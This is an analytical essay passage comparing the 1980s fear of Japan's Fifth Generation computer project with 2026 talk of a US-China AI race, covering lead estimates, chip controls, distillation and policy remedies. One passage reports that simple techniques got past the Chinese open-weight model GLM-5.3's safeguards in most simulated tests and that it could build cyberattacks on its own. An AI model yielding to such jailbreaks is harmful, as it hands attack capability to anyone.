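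The claim that the project trained people is harder to assess. The Nippon.com essay says that students of the Fifth Generation years became the professors who now teach AI in Japan, and that the Japanese AI society has 3,000 members, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the main international one. That is a large community for a country of Japan's size. But the essay also places Japan in a second group, far behind the leaders in deep learning, a method that owes very little to logic programming. The project may have given Japan many AI researchers but no lead in anything they later worked on.

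### The forecast and the 1990s

Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected Japan to gain its advantage by about the mid-1990s. By then ICOT had closed. American companies, led by Microsoft, held most of the world market for packaged software, and most personal computers ran on American processors. Roland concludes that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew between 1983 and 1993. Japan did better in chips, where its firms overtook American ones in world sales in the mid-1980s and kept the lead until about 1993.

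Farming kept shrinking, employing less than 3 percent of American workers throughout the 1990s and producing less than 2 percent of national output. If the "agrarian society" warning was about trade, these figures matter little, but it still did not come true, because Americans did not end up buying their computers' intelligence from Japan.

ICOT's machines failed with their own manufacturers and customers, for reasons that had nothing to do with Austin or the Pentagon. Even if Congress had given DARPA no money in 1983, ICOT would still have had a fast machine and no applications. This weakens the defence that the book's warning was conditional and that the United States heeded it. Roland gives the American programmes some credit for the widening lead, along with the chip makers, Microsoft and the film industry's computer graphics, but he adds that Japan was on the wrong path before the United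 States mobilised.

Much of the American success came from smaller computers, which neither country's planners had put at the centre of their plans. Texas Monthly criticises MCC's founders for preparing for a giant Japanese machine while the industry moved to small ones. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s, recommended in an appendix to a Defense Science Board report of December 1984 that the Pentagon back powerful microcomputers, which the market was already driving forward. There was still time then to change course. Roland says that the Strategic Computing Initiative neither anticipated that development nor led it. ICOT and DARPA had both invested in special machines for AI, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special ones lost most of their advantage.

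The timing may also have been wrong. The Nippon.com essay argues that ICOT had the right aim too early, before the web existed to supply the data. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland's history, similarly suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature and that more money might not have helped.

The market alone can't be credited with the internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a network that DARPA started paying for in the 1960s and that Kahn helped design. But this long-term funding began well before anyone worried about Japanese computers. When DARPA drew up its answer to the Fifth Generation, the manager responsible for networking chose to keep networking out of the programme. It was added in the late 1980s, but by then the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in the field.

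## How far does today's talk of an AI race with China repeat the 1983 argument?

American officials, members of Congress and AI companies now say about China most of what Feigenbaum and McCorduck said about Japan. They describe a shrinking lead, a huge prize for the winner and a rival government with a plan. Unlike Feigenbaum and McCorduck, few of them want a national laboratory. The facts are also less comforting than in 1983, because American companies already use Chinese AI models, whereas ICOT's machines found almost no customers.

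### A lead of about six months

Feigenbaum and McCorduck put the American lead at two to three years. The usual figure today is about six months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave that estimate at a Harvard forum in October 2026 (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In June, David Sacks, the Trump White House's former "AI czar", had put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

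These estimates agree with measurements. The research group Epoch AI scores models on a single index of capability. Since 2023, Chinese developers have taken an average of seven months to match an American score, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. If the United States had been losing its lead at one day per day, a seven-month lead in 2023 would have been gone by the middle of 2024. An average can hide a recent narrowing, but the two countries seem to have been advancing at roughly the same speed.

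A speaker can pick other 2026 figures to show either that the race is nearly tied or that America is well ahead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). In July, British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, then probably the best Chinese model. It scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026).

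Two months after that test, the Chinese company Zhipu had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced the first model able to do so. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited this finding in a joint report. They concluded that the assumption that Chinese models will stay "safely six months behind" no longer holds in areas such as cybersecurity.

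A five-month gap is hardly different from a six-month one, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The committees have a better point about safety. Anthropic had kept its own model from general release, whereas simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. A six-month lead gives limited protection if the follower then makes the same ability available to everyone.

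### What the winner would get

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Asia Times quotes the argument's next step, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". This is very close to the 1983 book's premise that the leader gains a decisive advantage. Today's talk of a race also repeats the comparison with the space race.

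Today's argument adds a new mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Goujon and Reynolds of the Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, puts this mechanism at the center of the debate over American technology controls. If it speeds up progress a lot, a short lead could be worth much more than it was in 1983.

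In a simple model, both countries follow the same path, China is T months behind, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(T/D). With a seven-month lag, that factor is about 1.5 if capability doubles every year and 128 if it doubles every month. The leader could therefore do far more with the same seven-month lead if capability grew faster.

The model assumes that the follower gets no help, but the people most worried about China say it gets plenty. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities, a method known as distillation. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic made a similar complaint in July when it asked for tighter export controls. If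 copying closes the gap in about half a year, the winner has about that long to make its lead permanent. Feigenbaum and McCorduck never explained why a rival couldn't copy the machines, and people making their argument today have evidence that China does copy. That is a good reason to guard the models, but the copying also makes a lasting monopoly less likely.

### One rival with one plan

The committees call China's release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American competitiveness, told the Harvard audience about a "Chinese playbook" of acquiring a technology, scaling it up at home and selling it cheaply abroad. His examples were 5G, drones and solar panels. In 1983, Schlossstein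 had argued in the same way from Japan's industrial record.

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that practically every congressional briefing on AI mentions Beijing's plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. The paper itself is about the brutal competition among Chinese AI companies. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese arrangement "managed pluralism". Both descriptions are compatible with state influence, and the House committees document some, including state investment funds and subsidised computing. But the committees also report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses at very low prices. A domestic price war would produce the same losses, so they don't prove a strategy of conquest.

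Observers in the 1980s also overestimated how united Japan was, since firms such as Hitachi joined the Fifth Generation project reluctantly. Chinese companies are competing eagerly to build AI, which may make them more dangerous rivals than companies pressed into joining a national project would be.

### The remedy, and who gains from it

Today's argument differs most from the 1983 one in the policies it recommends. The Action Plan asks the government to create conditions for "private sector-led innovation", cut regulation and enforce controls on chip exports. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Brian Babin (2026), who chairs the House committee to which Feigenbaum took his case, the science committee, argues that the race depends on smart policy, not government control.

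The old remedy still has supporters. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. By August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, was calling a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). The House committees want Washington to help "Build the American Alternative" to cheap Chinese models. The closest thing to a national project may be the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI in scientific research. IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it. That is less than 2 percent of American private investment in AI, which the AI Index puts at $285.9 billion.

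As in 1983, many speakers would gain from the policies they urge. The day after the Action Plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from technology companies. It quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who called President Trump an advantage no other country could have. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, competes with the Chinese companies those controls would hold back. Chinese commentators have also noticed this. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published a translation of a Washington think tank's report on Chinese AI, with an introduction that describes the report's security threats as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China, an interpretation that clearly serves China's own national interest.

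But these interests now favour different policies. Feigenbaum cited the race to argue for one large programme. Sacks cites it to argue against regulation, Anthropic to argue for export controls, and the House committees to argue for cheap American models. Chip controls also reduce Nvidia's sales. Because the same argument is used to support so many policies, it is little help in choosing between them, even if the race is real.

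### What is different about China

In 1983 Japan was an American ally, and the contest was mostly about trade. Today RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) counts Japan among the main American advantages. China is a military rival, so the United States restricts its access to advanced chips, whereas ICOT faced no such restrictions.

China has ways around the chip restrictions. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign computers raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. If the two figures are comparable, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply comes from smuggling and remote access. According to a December 2026 Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10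 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Better enforcement might therefore slow China considerably, whereas the United States had no comparable way to slow ICOT in 1983.

The other large difference is that Chinese models have found wide demand, which ICOT's single unproven design never did. The House committees investigating how American companies adopt Chinese models questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found such models in wide use across the economy. In this respect the "agrarian society" warning fits 2026 better than it fitted 1983, because Americans now get some of their machine intelligence from an Asian rival. The dependence is looser than the one Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined, because the supplier can't take back a model that a customer has downloaded. It can still charge for the next one or withhold it, and the committees say that Beijing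 has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck on China

Feigenbaum and McCorduck made the comparison themselves. On 10 July 2020 the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao printed an article on AI in Japan and China under both their names, to accompany a new Chinese edition of *The Fifth Generation*. They called ICOT's software rich in logic but poor in knowledge. They thought its managers had spent too much effort on Prolog, which was too rigid for describing complicated real objects and processes, and too little on getting knowledge into the machine. The parallel hardware was also slower than expected. Programs had to interrupt their parallel work to exchange intermediate results, so they ran at most twice as fast instead of ten times as fast.

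This verdict vindicates Feigenbaum's knowledge principle but counts against the 1983 book, which had presented the Japanese as the people who understood it. The article still praises MITI for its long commitment and for training hundreds of young engineers. It blames the companies for not sending their best engineers to the project, a problem MCC also had in Texas.

McCorduck probably wrote most of the half about China, since it switches from "we" to "I" and closely follows her 2019 memoir. She recalls that Americans watched Japan's plan with attention and some alarm, and that nearly forty years later China announced it would lead the world in AI by 2030. She repeats the investor Kai-Fu Lee's claim that a Go program's victory over human champions was China's "Sputnik moment". She grants that Chinese applications still relied on Western research, but thinks it nonsense to expect that to continue.

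Her memoir is much darker about China than the newspaper article. It discusses surveillance, censorship and autonomous weapons, which the article leaves out. Both texts draw on an article in the journal Science to explain why China has so much data. The memoir lists the country's size, its online commerce and social networks, and its "scant privacy protections". Wen Hui Bao prints an ellipsis in place of the words about privacy. It is unclear whether the authors or the newspaper made the cut.

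In both texts, McCorduck sees more than commercial rivalry between the United States and China, and she quotes an MIT professor who wants the US government to support science as China's does. McCorduck still believed in public funding, but she was also wary of the mood in Washington, and the memoir calls the "us vs. them" reaction to China predictable.

### The argument over race talk

The best evidence that a lead matters is what Anthropic did with one. It gave its hacking-capable model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Volz and Metz (2026) write in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that the Chinese government, like the American one, regards the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power.

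Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the usual story of an AI race misreads China. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), he attributes that story to "US tech titans and their supporters in government", who describe a desperate race to a superintelligence that will let the winner dominate the world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing wants it.

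The United States and China still compete, however, even though their aims differ. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. If she is right, the United States could lead in frontier models and still lose customers to China. Her argument supports Kulacki's description of China, but it doesn't support taking comfort from that description.

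The other objection is that racing makes AI more dangerous. Sullivan called avoiding a "race to the bottom" perhaps the most important race, because each side may skip safety measures to stay ahead. Sacks argues nearly the opposite, that America could lose its lead through too much regulation. Sullivan answers that guardrails could speed up innovation by giving a sceptical public a reason to trust it. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's view that any killer robots had better be American, saying he saw no difference between American and Chinese ones.

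Much depends on how long the lead is and how people are willing to use it. A country that is six months ahead can take some precautions, as Anthropic's limited release suggests. There is less room for caution if the race is "neck and neck", as Bajraktari describes it. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that some members of Congress fear China getting ahead even a little, which leaves no room for caution. An agreement between the two governments would ease the pressure, but Sullivan doubted that China was ready for one on the pace of development, and expectations were low before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026.

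### The Fifth Generation as a precedent

*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) treats Japan's 1981 announcement as the start of a global arms race that lasted over a decade, and draws lessons from it for the United States and China. The announcement did help researchers in other countries get money from their governments. But the term "arms race" doesn't fit well, because in an arms race each side reacts to the other. Japan doesn't seem to have raised its spending in response to DARPA's, and DARPA's programme changed little after the Soviet Union replaced Japan as its main justification.

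Some retellings exaggerate how closely 1980s Japan resembled today's picture of China. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* describes the project as a secret plan to dominate the semiconductor industry, but it was public from the start and aimed to build a computer that could reason.

The House committees chose other precedents. "The United States has seen this movie before," their chairmen write, citing the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and the drone maker DJI. They argue that in each case the warning came early and the response too late, and that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the telecoms equipment. The committees list only warnings that came true, so their examples can't show how often such warnings are right, and the one about the Fifth Generation was wrong. Still, their examples match Chinese AI better than ICOT does, because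 American customers had already bought the equipment and the drones.
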